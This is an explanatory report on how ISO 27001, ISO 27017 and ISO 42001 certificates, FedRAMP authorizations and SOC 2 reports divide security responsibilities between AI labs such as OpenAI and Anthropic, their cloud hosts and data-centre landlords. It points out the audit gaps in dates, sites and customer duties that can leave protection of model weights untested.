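A lab could leave the data centre's physical security controls out of its Statement of Applicability because another company runs the building, or it could mark them as applicable and note that the provider operates them. ISO 27001 allows either if the lab gives its reasons. Marking them as applicable is more accurate, because a technician could still steal a disk holding the lab's information, and the lab treats that risk through controls 5.19 to 5.23, which cover suppliers and cloud services.

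A lab's statement of applicability is harder to interpret because most labs also have offices. A "yes" beside the control on physical entry could refer only to a badge reader in an office lobby. EY CertifyPoint (2024) recorded all 93 Annex A controls as in scope on Google's 2024 infrastructure certificate. Google runs data centers, so a "yes" for physical entry means much more there than it would for a lab without any.

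The statement of applicability published by the security company Sophos (2025) shows how little detail such a document may contain. Its row for shared roles in the cloud has a "Yes" and a cross in a column, and it labels the remarks column as for internal reference. OpenAI lists a statement of applicability among the documents on its trust portal. A customer reviewing it should look for any explanation beside the physical controls, since a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the lab meant its own premises or its cloud provider's.

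### Shared roles in ISO/IEC 27017

ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance and controls for cloud customers and providers. In the 2015 edition, control CLD.6.3.1 covers shared roles and responsibilities. Its objective is to clarify the relationship between customer and provider, according to *Cloud computing*, a collection from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, that reprints the standard's text. A company that wants these controls in its ISO 27001 system should add them to its statement of applicability.

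The 2026 edition renumbers the shared-roles control as 5.38. According to ISO27001security, an information site about the standards, it is one of four cloud-specific controls, and a new control, 5.39, covers agreement on the roles of a cloud service partner. OpenAI's portal still cites the 2015 edition.

According to ISO27001security, the 2015 guidance also makes the customer accountable for the decision to use a service, and the provider accountable for the security stated in the agreement. A lab that wants its host to be accountable for staff access to its machines would therefore need a commitment on that access in the contract.

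ISO/IEC 27017 also has a control on keeping tenants apart (CLD.9.5.1 in the old edition, 8.35 in the new one). AWS holds an ISO/IEC 27017 certification, so its certifier should have considered this control. METR left it off its list of assumed AWS controls.

The shared-roles control requires each company to document the division of duties, but each company's auditor looks only at that company's version. Two companies may therefore both pass even if each assigns the same task to the other, as METR's and AWS's documents did with configuration.

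### Suppliers in ISO/IEC 42001

In Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, control A.10.2 is called "Allocating responsibilities", A.10.3 "Suppliers" and A.10.4 "Customers". (NIST, the US standards agency, lists the same titles under B.10.2 to B.10.4, which are the matching guidance in Annex B.)

Under A.10.2, a company must divide responsibilities across its AI system's life cycle among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. According to the accompanying guidance, as the British consultancy AvISO gives it, the company should document every party involved and its role. The examples include suppliers of data, suppliers of algorithms and models, and those who develop or use the system, but not suppliers of the machines it runs on. A cloud provider still counts as a supplier, but a lab could concentrate on its data vendors and follow the guidance's examples closely.

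Control A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that the lab's use of suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI (Edwards, 2024, *ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.10 Explained*). The lab largely decides what "responsible" means. A lab that counts the security of its weights as part of responsible development would have to consider that security when choosing a host, but one that defines its approach around fairness and transparency could give the data center little attention.

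In the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC (2023) tells companies to focus on features that are "unique to AI". Model weights arguably qualify, but door guards and disk shredders don't. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so a lab can hold the certificate without adopting any particular safeguard for its weights.

### What the certificates cover

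The hyperscalers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates mostly name AI products. AWS's certificate covers four services, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, counts eight certified Microsoft products. The ISO 27001 wording for the three hosts in this table comes from certificates that have since expired, though all three companies still advertise ISO 27001 certification.

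| Company | ISO 27001 scope | ISO/IEC 42001 scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Consumer and business products and models, in its role as AI producer and provider |
| Anthropic | Commercial products, according to its help page | Its AI management system; the announcement names no products |
| AWS | Specified services, data centers, and network and server hardware (2023 certificate) | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
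| Google Cloud | Selected infrastructure for enterprise customers at named data centers and offices (2024 certificate) | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, including their infrastructure (2024 certificate) | Eight products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft Foundry |

The hosts' ISO 27001 scopes include buildings and hardware, while OpenAI's covers only products, so a customer who wants evidence about the data center needs the host's certificate and has to check that it covers the right site. Google's 2024 certificate makes this fairly easy because it lists more than 100 data centers by city, numbered where a city has several. AWS's 2023 certificate lists regions such as "US East (Ohio)" and refers readers to a web page for the services, so a lab that trains in a new AWS building would have to ask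 AWS whether the building is in scope.

Scope can also vary within one provider. Microsoft's 2024 certificate covered the Azure OpenAI Service in its public cloud but not in its government cloud. OpenAI's security page lists three services under ISO 27001, but its July 2026 product list adds Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and for teachers. The longer list may reflect a newer certificate.

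Anthropic's scope wording is the hardest to compare because neither its ISO/IEC 42001 announcement (Anthropic, 2025) nor the CSA registry entry includes the scope statement. The announcement directs readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate.

### Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, one on top of the other

When a hospital uses Claude on Bedrock, two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are relevant, Amazon's and Anthropic's, both issued by Schellman. They are evidence that Amazon manages the AI risks of running Bedrock and that Anthropic manages the risks of developing Claude. Each company should have assessed its AI risks, assigned responsibilities and set up a process for its suppliers. This is useful to the hospital, especially if the model gives harmful answers and someone has to find out who should have caught them.

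Schellman certified Amazon's and Anthropic's management systems separately, not in a joint audit. The standard doesn't require it to compare Amazon's division of duties with Anthropic's.

AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the machines Anthropic rents from AWS to train Claude. The certificate covers four services, which don't include EC2, AWS's rented servers. It therefore applies to the platform on which customers use finished models, and the training machines depend on other AWS credentials.

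Neither the lab's nor the host's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires anyone to test how well the host's buildings protect the weights. The host's ISO 27001 certificate is more relevant because it covers the data centers, and the certifier examines a sample of the controls. But the certifier doesn't have to choose the building that holds a particular lab's weights or find out which servers they are on. The lab's ISO 27001 auditor could ask how the lab deals with theft by the host's staff, particularly if the lab's own risk assessment lists it. The lab could answer with a contract and the host's audit reports, without anyone having tested the building's physical access controls.

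A lab can also be its cloud provider's supplier. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed its 2026 recertification under ISO/IEC 42001 with no nonconformities, in an assessment that included supplier management, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Copilot depends on models from OpenAI, so Microsoft has to show that it manages OpenAI as a supplier.

### Is it enough to certify the process?

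The main argument for this design, as for the carve-out method, is that a separate audit of AWS for every customer would be wasteful. Letting thousands of auditors into the buildings would also be a security problem. Relying on the provider's audit leaves the lab's auditor free to look for mistakes in the lab's own work.

Certifying a process also suits labs that keep adding hosts, as Anthropic did in 2026. A working supplier process should apply to each new host before the lab puts anything valuable there, whereas a list of one provider's controls would soon be out of date. The lab can also set stricter requirements for a host that holds model weights than for one that holds marketing videos.

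However, a lab can have a good process and still have a weak supplier. The security company UpGuard writes that control 5.23 "isn't a control about whether your cloud provider is secure". Suppose a lab asks its host which technicians can reach its machines, and the host declines to answer. The lab can record the risk and have a senior manager accept it. ISO 27001 lets the people responsible for a risk accept whatever remains after treatment, so the lab could keep its certificate without getting an answer.

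A lab's auditor may accept the host's ISO certificate as evidence in the lab's supplier review, even though that certificate may carry a disclaimer of any assurance about the host's performance. A SOC 2 Type 2 report would be stronger evidence, but the five supplier controls don't specifically require one.

The argument from waste is probably strong enough for most customers. A company that is unhappy with its host's security can move its website elsewhere, and control 5.23 requires it to have a process for leaving. A frontier lab can't move as easily, because few companies can supply computing on the scale it needs and it may have committed billions of dollars to one of them. Its exit plan could satisfy an auditor and still be too expensive to use. Moving also wouldn't help with model weights that someone had already copied.

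## How does a FedRAMP authorization divide controls between cloud and lab?

FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, requires a company to record where each control on a long government list comes from. SOC 2 and ISO audits require much less detail about the cloud provider. FedRAMP 20x, the newer process, which OpenAI used, replaces much of the Rev5 record with automated checks. Under either process, the division of controls also depends on who sells the model. An agency that buys Claude from Amazon relies mainly on Amazon's authorization, and Anthropic becomes one of Amazon's suppliers.

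### An origin for every control

NIST publishes the underlying catalog of controls, SP 800-53, whose fifth revision gives Rev5 its name. FedRAMP selects a set of these controls, called a baseline, for each of three levels of potential harm from a breach: Low, Moderate and High. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) matches FedRAMP's newer labels to these levels. Class B is roughly Low, Class C is roughly Moderate and Class D is High, with a new entry-level Class A below them.

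NIST calls a control "common" if several systems inherit it from one source, and "hybrid" if one part is common and each system supplies the rest. The guards at a data center are a common control for every service that runs there. Incident response is often hybrid, because one team may handle alerts for the whole company while each system has its own recovery plan.

FedRAMP (2023) gives applicants a template with an entry for each control in the Low baseline. In each entry, the applicant explains how it meets the requirement and ticks a box for the control's origin.

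| Origin | Who does the work | FedRAMP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The applicant, through company-wide safeguards, safeguards for this system, or both | Scans of the corporate network and of the service's databases |
| Configured by customer | The agency, by choosing settings | User profiles and permitted network addresses |
| Provided by customer | The agency, by adding its own hardware or software | A single sign-on system for two-factor login |
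| Shared | The applicant and the agency | Security awareness training |
| Inherited | Another provider that already has a FedRAMP authorization | Physical security at the company that rents out the machines |

The template uses "hybrid" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean a mix of the applicant's own company-wide and system-specific safeguards. It uses "shared" for safeguards divided between the applicant and its customer.

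A company can inherit controls only from a service with its own FedRAMP authorization. If its host lacks one, the company is fully responsible for the controls, even those the host carries out. For example, a lab that moved a government service into a dedicated facility run by a company without an authorization would be responsible for that company's guards. A company also cannot fully inherit controls that require policies and procedures. A lab with no data center still needs to describe its part in the physical security policy, although FedRAMP accepts that this part may be small.

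FedRAMP covers inherited controls more thoroughly than the list of assumed controls in a typical SOC 2 report. METR, for example, assumed only that AWS guarded its buildings and destroyed old hardware. Even FedRAMP's Low baseline has entries for process isolation, which keeps running programs apart, and for maintenance personnel. A lab has to include those entries even when its host handles them.

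A lab's entries for inherited controls can be very brief. In one passage of the template, FedRAMP tells companies to describe what they inherit from the other provider. In another, it tells companies that build on rented infrastructure to tick the box and write only the word "Inherited". FedRAMP's reviewers then decide whether the set of inherited controls is appropriate. A complete record may therefore name the host beside fifty controls without explaining how the host performs any of them. Readers need the host's own FedRAMP package to find that out.

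### Who tests what

An accredited third-party assessment organization tests the applicant's part of each shared control and confirms that customers can inherit the controls the applicant offers them. Agencies implement, document and test the controls assigned to them, and the applicant does not have to arrange testing of the agencies' work.

The provider applying for authorization gives agencies a customer responsibility matrix, a table that lists for each control what the provider does and what the customer must do. The agency builds its security plan from this matrix. This should prevent conflicts like the one between METR's and AWS's documents over configuration. The agency can still misread the matrix or neglect its share, and the provider's assessor wouldn't notice.

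A lab that sells to agencies is the customer in its cloud provider's matrix and the provider in the matrix it gives to agencies. If AWS requires its customers to turn on a type of logging, the lab has to turn it on or pass the duty to the agency. An agency that reads only the lab's matrix would not know about a duty the lab had missed.

### Counting controls at cloud.gov

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, also operates cloud.gov, a platform where other agencies build applications. *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* gives a rough breakdown of the 323 controls in the Moderate baseline. The last row below is the total minus the other two rows.

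| Who is responsible | Controls | Share of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| cloud.gov (fully inherited) | About 155 | 48% |
| cloud.gov and the agency (shared) | 98 | 30% |
| The agency | About 70 | 22% |

For an inherited control, the agency writes "INH" in its security plan and refers to cloud.gov's documents. It doesn't retest the control each year, because cloud.gov's monitoring covers it. The agency documents and tests its own portion of a shared control, and handles the remaining controls entirely itself.

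*Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model* gives four examples of shared controls. For vulnerability scanning, cloud.gov scans the platform and the agency scans its application's code. For security fixes, cloud.gov patches the platform and the agency updates its application. They divide baseline configuration and logging the same way.

The agency's share of the work also depends on how it uses the platform, so two agencies with the same matrix can have different amounts to do. If an agency relies on cloud.gov's standard software packages for running applications, cloud.gov patches the programming language and operating system. But if the agency brings its own container, a bundle that includes parts of an operating system, it has to patch those parts itself.

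The same cloud.gov page puts inherited and shared controls together at about 60% of the total, but its counts of 155 and 98 add up to 78%. An older cloud.gov page, *FedRAMP Authorized*, probably explains the difference. It lists 155 controls as "fully or partially inheritable" out of a baseline of at least 261, which is 59%. Cloud.gov may have kept the 155 and the 60% when FedRAMP moved to the larger baseline. If so, the number of fully inherited controls could be well below 155, since the older figure included partial ones. An agency would have to request the current matrix to find out.

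Even an accurate count of controls is a poor measure of risk, because it gives emergency lighting the same weight as access enforcement. An agency could inherit most of its controls and still lose its data through a failure in one of the 70 it operates alone.

Cloud.gov also inherits controls. *Cloud.gov Overview for Assessors* notes that it runs on AWS GovCloud, a set of AWS regions for US government work. When an agency marks the control for server room locks as inherited from cloud.gov, cloud.gov has presumably inherited it from AWS.

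### How 20x changes the evidence

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. The first pilot was for Low services only, and FedRAMP (2025) required each service to run on an already authorized cloud and use only authorized third-party resources. The second pilot extended the process to Moderate services. FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they took effect for new 20x applicants on July 4.

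20x mainly changes how a company shows that it is secure. Under Rev5, the company writes a paragraph about each control, and an assessor examines the control and reports on it. Under 20x, it has to meet a shorter set of goals called Key Security Indicators and produce measurable evidence that it does. In the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required companies to automate this validation as far as possible. For example, a lab might run a program that checks the encryption settings of every storage system several times a day and records any failure, instead of writing that it encrypts its storage.

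FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes several indicators that deal with the boundary between a company and its suppliers. One requires a company to continually compare its use and configuration of third-party systems with the original provider's guidance. A lab on AWS would have to keep checking its settings against AWS's advice. This improves on a matrix that only assigns configuration to the lab, because settings can change after an assessment.

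FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk* (2026) lists two more indicators. A company must keep identifying, reviewing and reducing the risks from its suppliers, and it must automatically monitor third-party software for new vulnerabilities. It can do this monitoring through a service or through a contract that requires the supplier to notify it. AWS counts only these two indicators under supply chain risk and eight under service configuration.

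Automated checks have the same limit as the auditor's tests of Iterative's cloud settings. A lab's program can query AWS to find out whether a disk is encrypted or who has permission to read it, but AWS's software returns the answer. The lab therefore still needs AWS's authorization or other evidence that the software enforces the setting.

### What the scope rules ask about the host

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) determines which systems an assessment includes. A system is in scope if it is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. For each third-party resource in scope, the company must document:

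1. how it generally uses and configures the resource;
2. why it uses the resource;
3. what it does to reduce the potential effect on federal customer data;
4. which compensating controls, meaning substitute safeguards, it has in place for the same purpose.

The Rev5 template doesn't require a company to justify its choice of host or explain how it limits the damage if the host fails. Both are worth asking a lab about, and "We encrypt agency data with keys the host can't reach" would be a much better answer than "Inherited".

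The scope rule applies to every relevant third-party resource, whether or not it has a FedRAMP authorization, and drops the first pilot's requirement that suppliers be authorized. A lab could presumably use an unauthorized supplier if it explained the choice and reduced the risk. This gives the lab more freedom, but the agency now has to judge the lab's explanation instead of checking for an authorization, and it might reject that explanation.

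20x also drops the entry for each control where the company states that control's origin. FedRAMP still links its indicators to related SP 800-53 controls, so an assessor can trace one to the other. But while Rev5 has a place to record whether the lab or the host destroys old disks, a reader may have to search for the answer under 20x. The new scope rules will apply to new Rev5 applicants from January 2027, which will make the two processes more alike.

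The scope test concerns federal customer data, which doesn't include a lab's model weights. The servers that answer an agency's prompts hold a copy of the weights, but they are in scope because they handle the prompts. A training cluster that holds the same weights but no agency data is in scope only if it is likely to affect that data. Tampering with a model before agencies use it might meet this test, but copying the weights probably wouldn't, because the agency's data would be just as safe. FedRAMP could therefore certify a lab's government service even if the lab protected its weights badly everywhere else.

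### OpenAI's pilot certification

OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization on April 27, 2026, but its FedRAMP Marketplace entry lists it as certified as of January 9. The entry doesn't include a reason for the difference. It lists the certification as a "20x Pilot" at Class C, through the "Program" path, in which FedRAMP reviews the service without an agency sponsor.

In early November 2026 the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules, as Will reported. OpenAI and about a dozen others held pilot certifications at that level. Existing 20x services must follow the new scope rules from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. OpenAI will presumably have to update its description of its hosts by then.

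The Marketplace shows one agency authorization letter for OpenAI, but the number of agencies using it is probably higher. In a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP acknowledged that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products.

OpenAI's package covers the service itself, its Minimum Assessment Scope, the supported features, shared-responsibility expectations, and evidence and validation materials. Agencies can request access by email. The public announcement doesn't name the underlying cloud provider or list any of the shared-responsibility expectations, so it isn't clear whether they form a full customer responsibility matrix.

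OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes some of the agency's responsibilities. The agency must send every API request to a separate government address and use only supported methods and models. It must install a file of required settings before anyone uses an API key in the desktop app. It also manages who belongs to its ChatGPT workspace and decides how long to keep conversations. The government version has fewer features than the commercial one and stricter limits on access, but OpenAI doesn't specify on the page whether those limits apply to its own staff, the host's staff or both.

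### The same models through different sellers

A federal agency can get models from OpenAI or Anthropic in several ways. The authorization details in this table come from the companies' own pages where possible. The division of duties is inferred from how each product works, since the full responsibility matrices aren't public.

| Route | Who holds the authorization | Lab's main duties | Agency's main duties |
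|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and API, from OpenAI | OpenAI (20x Moderate, pilot) | Run the service, configure the host and manage the risk from it | Accounts, settings, data |
| ChatGPT Gov in the agency's Azure environment | Microsoft, for Azure | Supply the application and its updates | Install, configure, patch and run the application |
| OpenAI API and Codex in AWS GovCloud | Presumably AWS (High) | Supply the models and software | Permissions, applications, data |
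| Claude for Government, from Anthropic | Palantir (Rev5 High) | Run the application inside Palantir's environment | Accounts, settings, devices |
| Claude Enterprise and API, from Anthropic | Nobody yet | Everything a provider owes, without a FedRAMP authorization | Use only where FedRAMP isn't required |
| Claude on Bedrock (GovCloud) or Vertex AI | AWS or Google (High) | Supply the models | Permissions, applications, data |

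When OpenAI offers its own managed service, FedRAMP treats OpenAI as the provider. The agency can therefore hold OpenAI responsible for both the application and its use of the cloud host, although the host still performs the physical controls.

An agency that uses ChatGPT Gov hosts the application itself and gets the models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI doesn't include ChatGPT Gov in its table of FedRAMP products. That seems consistent with FedRAMP's scope rules, which exclude software that an agency installs on its own systems if the software's maker doesn't help run it. Microsoft's authorization covers the platform, but the agency has to assess the application as part of its own system. Hosting the application lets the agency decide who can log in and where records are kept, but an agency with few security engineers may find that this control doesn't justify the extra work.

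OpenAI lists its API and Codex on AWS GovCloud at FedRAMP High and at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department level for sensitive unclassified data. The service OpenAI manages itself reaches only FedRAMP Moderate. An agency with more sensitive data therefore has to use the models on AWS's platform, where AWS takes over most of the provider's duties. The agency still sets permissions and secures whatever it builds on the API.

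### Anthropic's government service and Palantir's authorization

Claude for Government, which Anthropic calls its FedRAMP High product, relies on an authorization that belongs to Palantir, a data software company. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the product runs on FedStart, a Palantir service that lets other companies run software inside Palantir's authorized environment. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* entry dates the certification to November 2024, several months before Anthropic joined FedStart. The entry shows six authorizations and 23 reuses by other agencies, but these are for Palantir's whole listing, so they don't show how many agencies approved Claude.

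Palantir also relies on other cloud companies. Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantirs FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*, a press release from April 2025, describes a plan to host the application on Google Cloud and run the models through services such as Amazon Bedrock. If that arrangement still holds, one agency's conversation with Claude could depend on Anthropic, Palantir, Google and Amazon. Palantir holds the FedRAMP certification and would inherit the controls for the data center buildings from Google and Amazon.

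Anthropic keeps some duties. Two people must approve sensitive operations on its side, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). It also publishes a guide to secure settings and sends the change notices that FedRAMP requires. Conversations stay on the agency's computers, so the agency has to protect those machines. The desktop application may fall outside FedRAMP's scope because the agency installs it, but sign-in and the model's work go through the authorized environment.

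Anthropic is seeking a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization in its own name for Claude Enterprise. In late 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace listed its application as not yet certified, with no agency authorizations. The API that Anthropic runs itself isn't authorized either.

Billing doesn't reliably show who holds a FedRAMP authorization or who is responsible for the controls. Anthropic sells and bills for Claude for Government, but Palantir holds the authorization. AWS bills some customers for Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic runs that API, which has no FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic warns customers that buying through AWS's online store doesn't change a product's status. Price can be misleading too. Under a deal described in Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), agencies get the same 40% discount when they buy directly and, in the coming months, through cloud providers,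 regardless of who is responsible for the controls.

### When the lab is the supplier

If an agency uses Claude through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, Amazon is the provider and Anthropic supplies a component. Anthropic describes its models in this setting as "software components, not cloud services" and tells customers that their compliance comes through the hosting platform. AWS authorizes each model separately for GovCloud, so an agency has to check that the exact model is authorized, as well as the platform. A new version of Claude isn't automatically available there when Anthropic releases it.

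AWS operates the service and has to manage Anthropic as a supplier, which reverses the usual relationship. The agency inherits controls from AWS, and Anthropic's SOC 2 report or ISO certificate isn't a substitute for them.

FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines include controls on supply chains and component authenticity. AWS could use them to show that it received the model file unaltered from Anthropic. That wouldn't show whether someone at Anthropic had tampered with the model during training. AWS could ask Anthropic for evidence about that, but FedRAMP doesn't assess Anthropic's training systems merely because AWS sells the model.

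The lab also gives up some control over its weights, because they are stored on a platform that AWS operates. AWS's authorization is meant to protect the agency's data. Any limits on which AWS employees can access the weights would have to be in Anthropic's contract with AWS, and an agency's FedRAMP review wouldn't normally enforce that contract.

A platform's authorization also doesn't determine whether an agency may use a particular supplier. Claude on Bedrock in AWS GovCloud is approved for Impact Level 5, but in March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal court ruled one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court upheld a separate one in September. According to Anthropic, the restriction still applies to using Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, but not to other federal agencies. A defense contractor could therefore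 have an authorized platform with every control assigned and still be unable to use Claude on it for the department's contracts.

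## Where do the lab's reports and the provider's reports fail to meet?

A lab and its cloud provider can both honestly pass their audits and still leave part of the lab's computing without audit evidence. Their reports may cover different months. The lab may use a building or service that the provider's auditor hasn't examined, or a building that the provider rents from someone else. The provider may also expect the lab to do something that the lab never put on its own list of controls.

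### Three months on the provider's word

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, while AWS's Spring 2026 report ends on March 31, 2026. OpenAI's current list of carved-out suppliers isn't public, but as an illustration, suppose that it carved out AWS and used the Spring report to check on it. The Spring report covers the first nine months of OpenAI's audit period, so OpenAI would have no SOC 2 opinion on AWS's controls for April, May and June 2026.

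It would instead have a bridge letter, which is the provider's own statement about the time since its last audited period. No auditor gives an opinion on it. AWS publishes a new letter in the first week of each month, according to AWS's *SOC*, a page of answers about its reports. Microsoft writes one each quarter for Azure, according to its *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3*.

| | AWS | Azure |
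|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 periods | 12 months to March 31 and to September 30 | The same |
| Time from end of period to report | About 9–10 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| New bridge letter | First week of each month | First week of each quarter |
| What the letter covers | From the last report to the letter's publication | The previous three months |

In mid-June 2026, an AWS customer could download a letter that covered the period up to the beginning of June. An Azure customer's newest letter, issued in April, covered only January to March, leaving nothing in writing for the ten weeks after March. For a lab with OpenAI's dates, this difference disappears in July, when both companies' letters extend to June 30.

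AWS says the letter's coverage starts at "the date of the last issued SOC report", which presumably means the end of the audited period. If AWS meant the day it issued the report, the letter would leave out April and most of May.

A bridge letter is still useful because a provider that knows of a major change or failure would have to disclose it or sign a false statement. But if a control stopped working in April and nobody at the provider noticed, the letter would be wrong even though the provider wrote it in good faith.

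Readers who go back to check can fill the gap later with AWS's Fall 2026 report, which should cover October 2025 to September 2026, including the three missing months. On AWS's usual schedule, it would come out in late November or early December. Each report overlaps the previous one by six months, so AWS's auditor eventually covers every month. But OpenAI's report is already out, and its auditor wouldn't normally reopen it even if AWS's auditor later found an exception from May.

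AWS has one audit report that covers exactly the same dates as OpenAI's, announced in *Summer 2026 SOC 1 report is now available* (2026). But a SOC 1 report covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and AWS sets the control objectives itself instead of using the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Ernst & Young performs both audits, and some controls, such as entry to data centers, probably appear in both. OpenAI could use the SOC 1 report as partial evidence for April to June, which would be better than relying on a letter alone.

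OpenAI's customers have a similar problem with its reports. Its previous SOC 2 report covered only January to June 2025. Unless OpenAI issued another in between, a bank that checked in June 2026 was relying on evidence almost a year old.

### Is the new campus on the list?

AWS's Spring 2026 report covered 188 services, up from the 185 reported in *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*. AWS lists services rather than chips, so a lab that rents Amazon's Trainium chips through EC2 can reasonably count them under EC2, which was on the 2024 list. But the lab still wouldn't know whether the auditor had tested anything specific to those machines, such as how AWS updates the chips' firmware.

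A provider can also add a service or region to its audit partway through the period. AWS's public SOC 3 report for October 2023 to September 2024 covers Verified Access, which controls who can reach a company's applications, only from August 15, 2024, less than seven weeks before the period ended. It covers the Calgary and Tel Aviv regions only from February 15, four and a half months into the period. Anyone who checked only the dates on the cover would assume the audit covered all three for the full year. This matters more to AI labs than to most customers, because labs are often among the first to use new hardware and new sites.

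Some services are only partly in scope. The 2024 list included SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models, but excluded the outside workers who can label data through it. A lab that sent these workers sensitive data would need other evidence about who saw it.

A new cloud may need its own report. In January 2026 AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically and logically separate from its other regions and has a dedicated SOC 2 report. AWS describes that report as covering the design and implementation of controls, and doesn't mention how they worked over time. A lab that moved its European customers' data there might therefore have only an opinion on the design of the controls, where it previously had twelve months of test results.

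Buildings are harder to check than services. AWS lists its data centers by region, and its *Compliance FAQs* describes their locations as strictly confidential. AWS adds new regions to its SOC reports at the next available review cycle, but a new AI campus inside an existing region could become part of the audited system without any visible change to the list. AWS may have applied its usual controls there from the first day, but the auditor, who can't visit every building, may never have been there.

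A lab could reasonably expect AWS to confirm in writing a campus that AWS runs only for that lab, since AWS has already listed sites with restricted access. Its 2024 list marks three locations, in Noida, Singapore and Lee's Summit, Missouri, as Dedicated Local Zones that "may not be available to all customers".

A listed service can run at a site that isn't listed. AWS Outposts, for example, is on the 2024 list, but it puts AWS's equipment in the customer's own data center or in space the customer rents. AWS doesn't employ the guards at those sites.

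### When the host has a landlord

Many computing companies use colocation, which means they install their own machines in another company's data center. CoreWeave, one of the six cloud companies on OpenAI's supplier list, does this. CoreWeave's *Security* says the company requires its colocation providers to adhere to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts.

CoreWeave's *Trust Center* shows a SOC 2 Type 2 badge and three ISO badges, but customers have to request the audit reports under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders therefore can't see how CoreWeave's auditor treats the landlords. If CoreWeave carves them out, and OpenAI carves out CoreWeave, then OpenAI's auditor assumes that CoreWeave's controls work, and CoreWeave's auditor assumes that the landlords' controls work. A reader would then find tests of the door locks only in the landlords' own reports.

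CoreWeave's requirement is good, but "adhere" is vague. A landlord could follow the SOC 2 criteria without an audit, or have a SOC 2 report that covers only other buildings. A lab would want CoreWeave to confirm that each landlord has a Type 2 report covering the building that houses the lab's machines.

A cloud provider may itself rely on another company's data centers. Flexential, a data center and cloud company, named Equinix as a subservice organization in its SOC 3 report for the year to October 2023, because it kept its European cloud equipment in Equinix's buildings. A company that used Flexential's cloud in Europe would also have needed Equinix's report to learn about the guards at those buildings.

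Data center landlords can be much more precise than AWS about location. Digital Realty's SOC 2 report for 2023 identifies 18 data centers by code, from DUS1 to FRA16, so a tenant can see whether its building is included. If Digital Realty still reports by calendar year, though, its 2025 reporting period ended six months before OpenAI's audit period did. A lab could therefore have one gap in dates between its own report and its host's, and another between its host's report and the landlord's.

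UHY, an accounting firm, advises companies that depend on a carved-out supplier for their financial reporting to consider getting that supplier's own SOC 1 report or other evidence. The same advice makes sense for security, but it's harder to follow when the supplier serves the lab's provider rather than the lab itself. Digital Realty restricts its report to its own management and specified users, who include its customers. A lab that rents machines from a Digital Realty tenant isn't obviously a specified user, so it might have to ask the tenant to obtain permission.

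Some companies also depend on several hosts. CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, published a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to May 31, 2026. In the opinion, the auditor refers to "various subservice organizations" for data centers and cloud hosting but doesn't name them. The auditor assumes that the necessary controls work at all of them. A lab with six hosts could receive the same kind of opinion, and some of those hosts could have landlords of their own.

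### Duties on one list only

The provider's auditor doesn't test the tasks that the provider leaves to its customers, and the lab's auditor mainly tests the controls that the lab has listed. If the provider leaves a task to the lab and the lab lists no control for it, both auditors may miss it.

AWS's full list of what customers must do is in its confidential SOC 2 report, but its 2024 SOC 3 report describes features that require some action by the customer. For example, AWS's key management service logs every request to use an encryption key, including who made it, but customers can see those records only after they turn on another service, CloudTrail. Suppose a lab creates a new account for model weights and forgets to turn CloudTrail on. AWS has done its part by logging the requests. The lab's auditor might check logging on the accounts that serve ChatGPT-style products and find nothing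 wrong, even though the lab couldn't see who had used the keys to its weights.

Deletion can go wrong in a similar way. When a customer closes an account, AWS isolates it, and the customer can restore it and its contents for up to 90 days. If a lab closed an account and recorded the weights in it as destroyed, that record could be wrong for three months. The lab's own procedures would need to include deleting the files before closing the account.

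The best evidence that auditors overlook customers' duties comes from financial audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of US public companies and brokers. Its staff report *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) describes audits of companies that used an outside service to process and record their revenue. The auditors relied on controls over that data. The service's SOC report specified controls that the customer should have in place, but the auditors did not test whether those controls worked.

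PCAOB staff don't say how often this happened. About 17% of the inspectors' initial comments on audits in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved some failure to test data or reports properly, but most of those may have had nothing to do with outside services. The PCAOB also doesn't inspect SOC 2 examinations. Still, a lab's SOC 2 auditor could easily make the same mistake, since the auditors who made it were professionals whose work was open to inspection and who had a SOC report listing the controls to look for.

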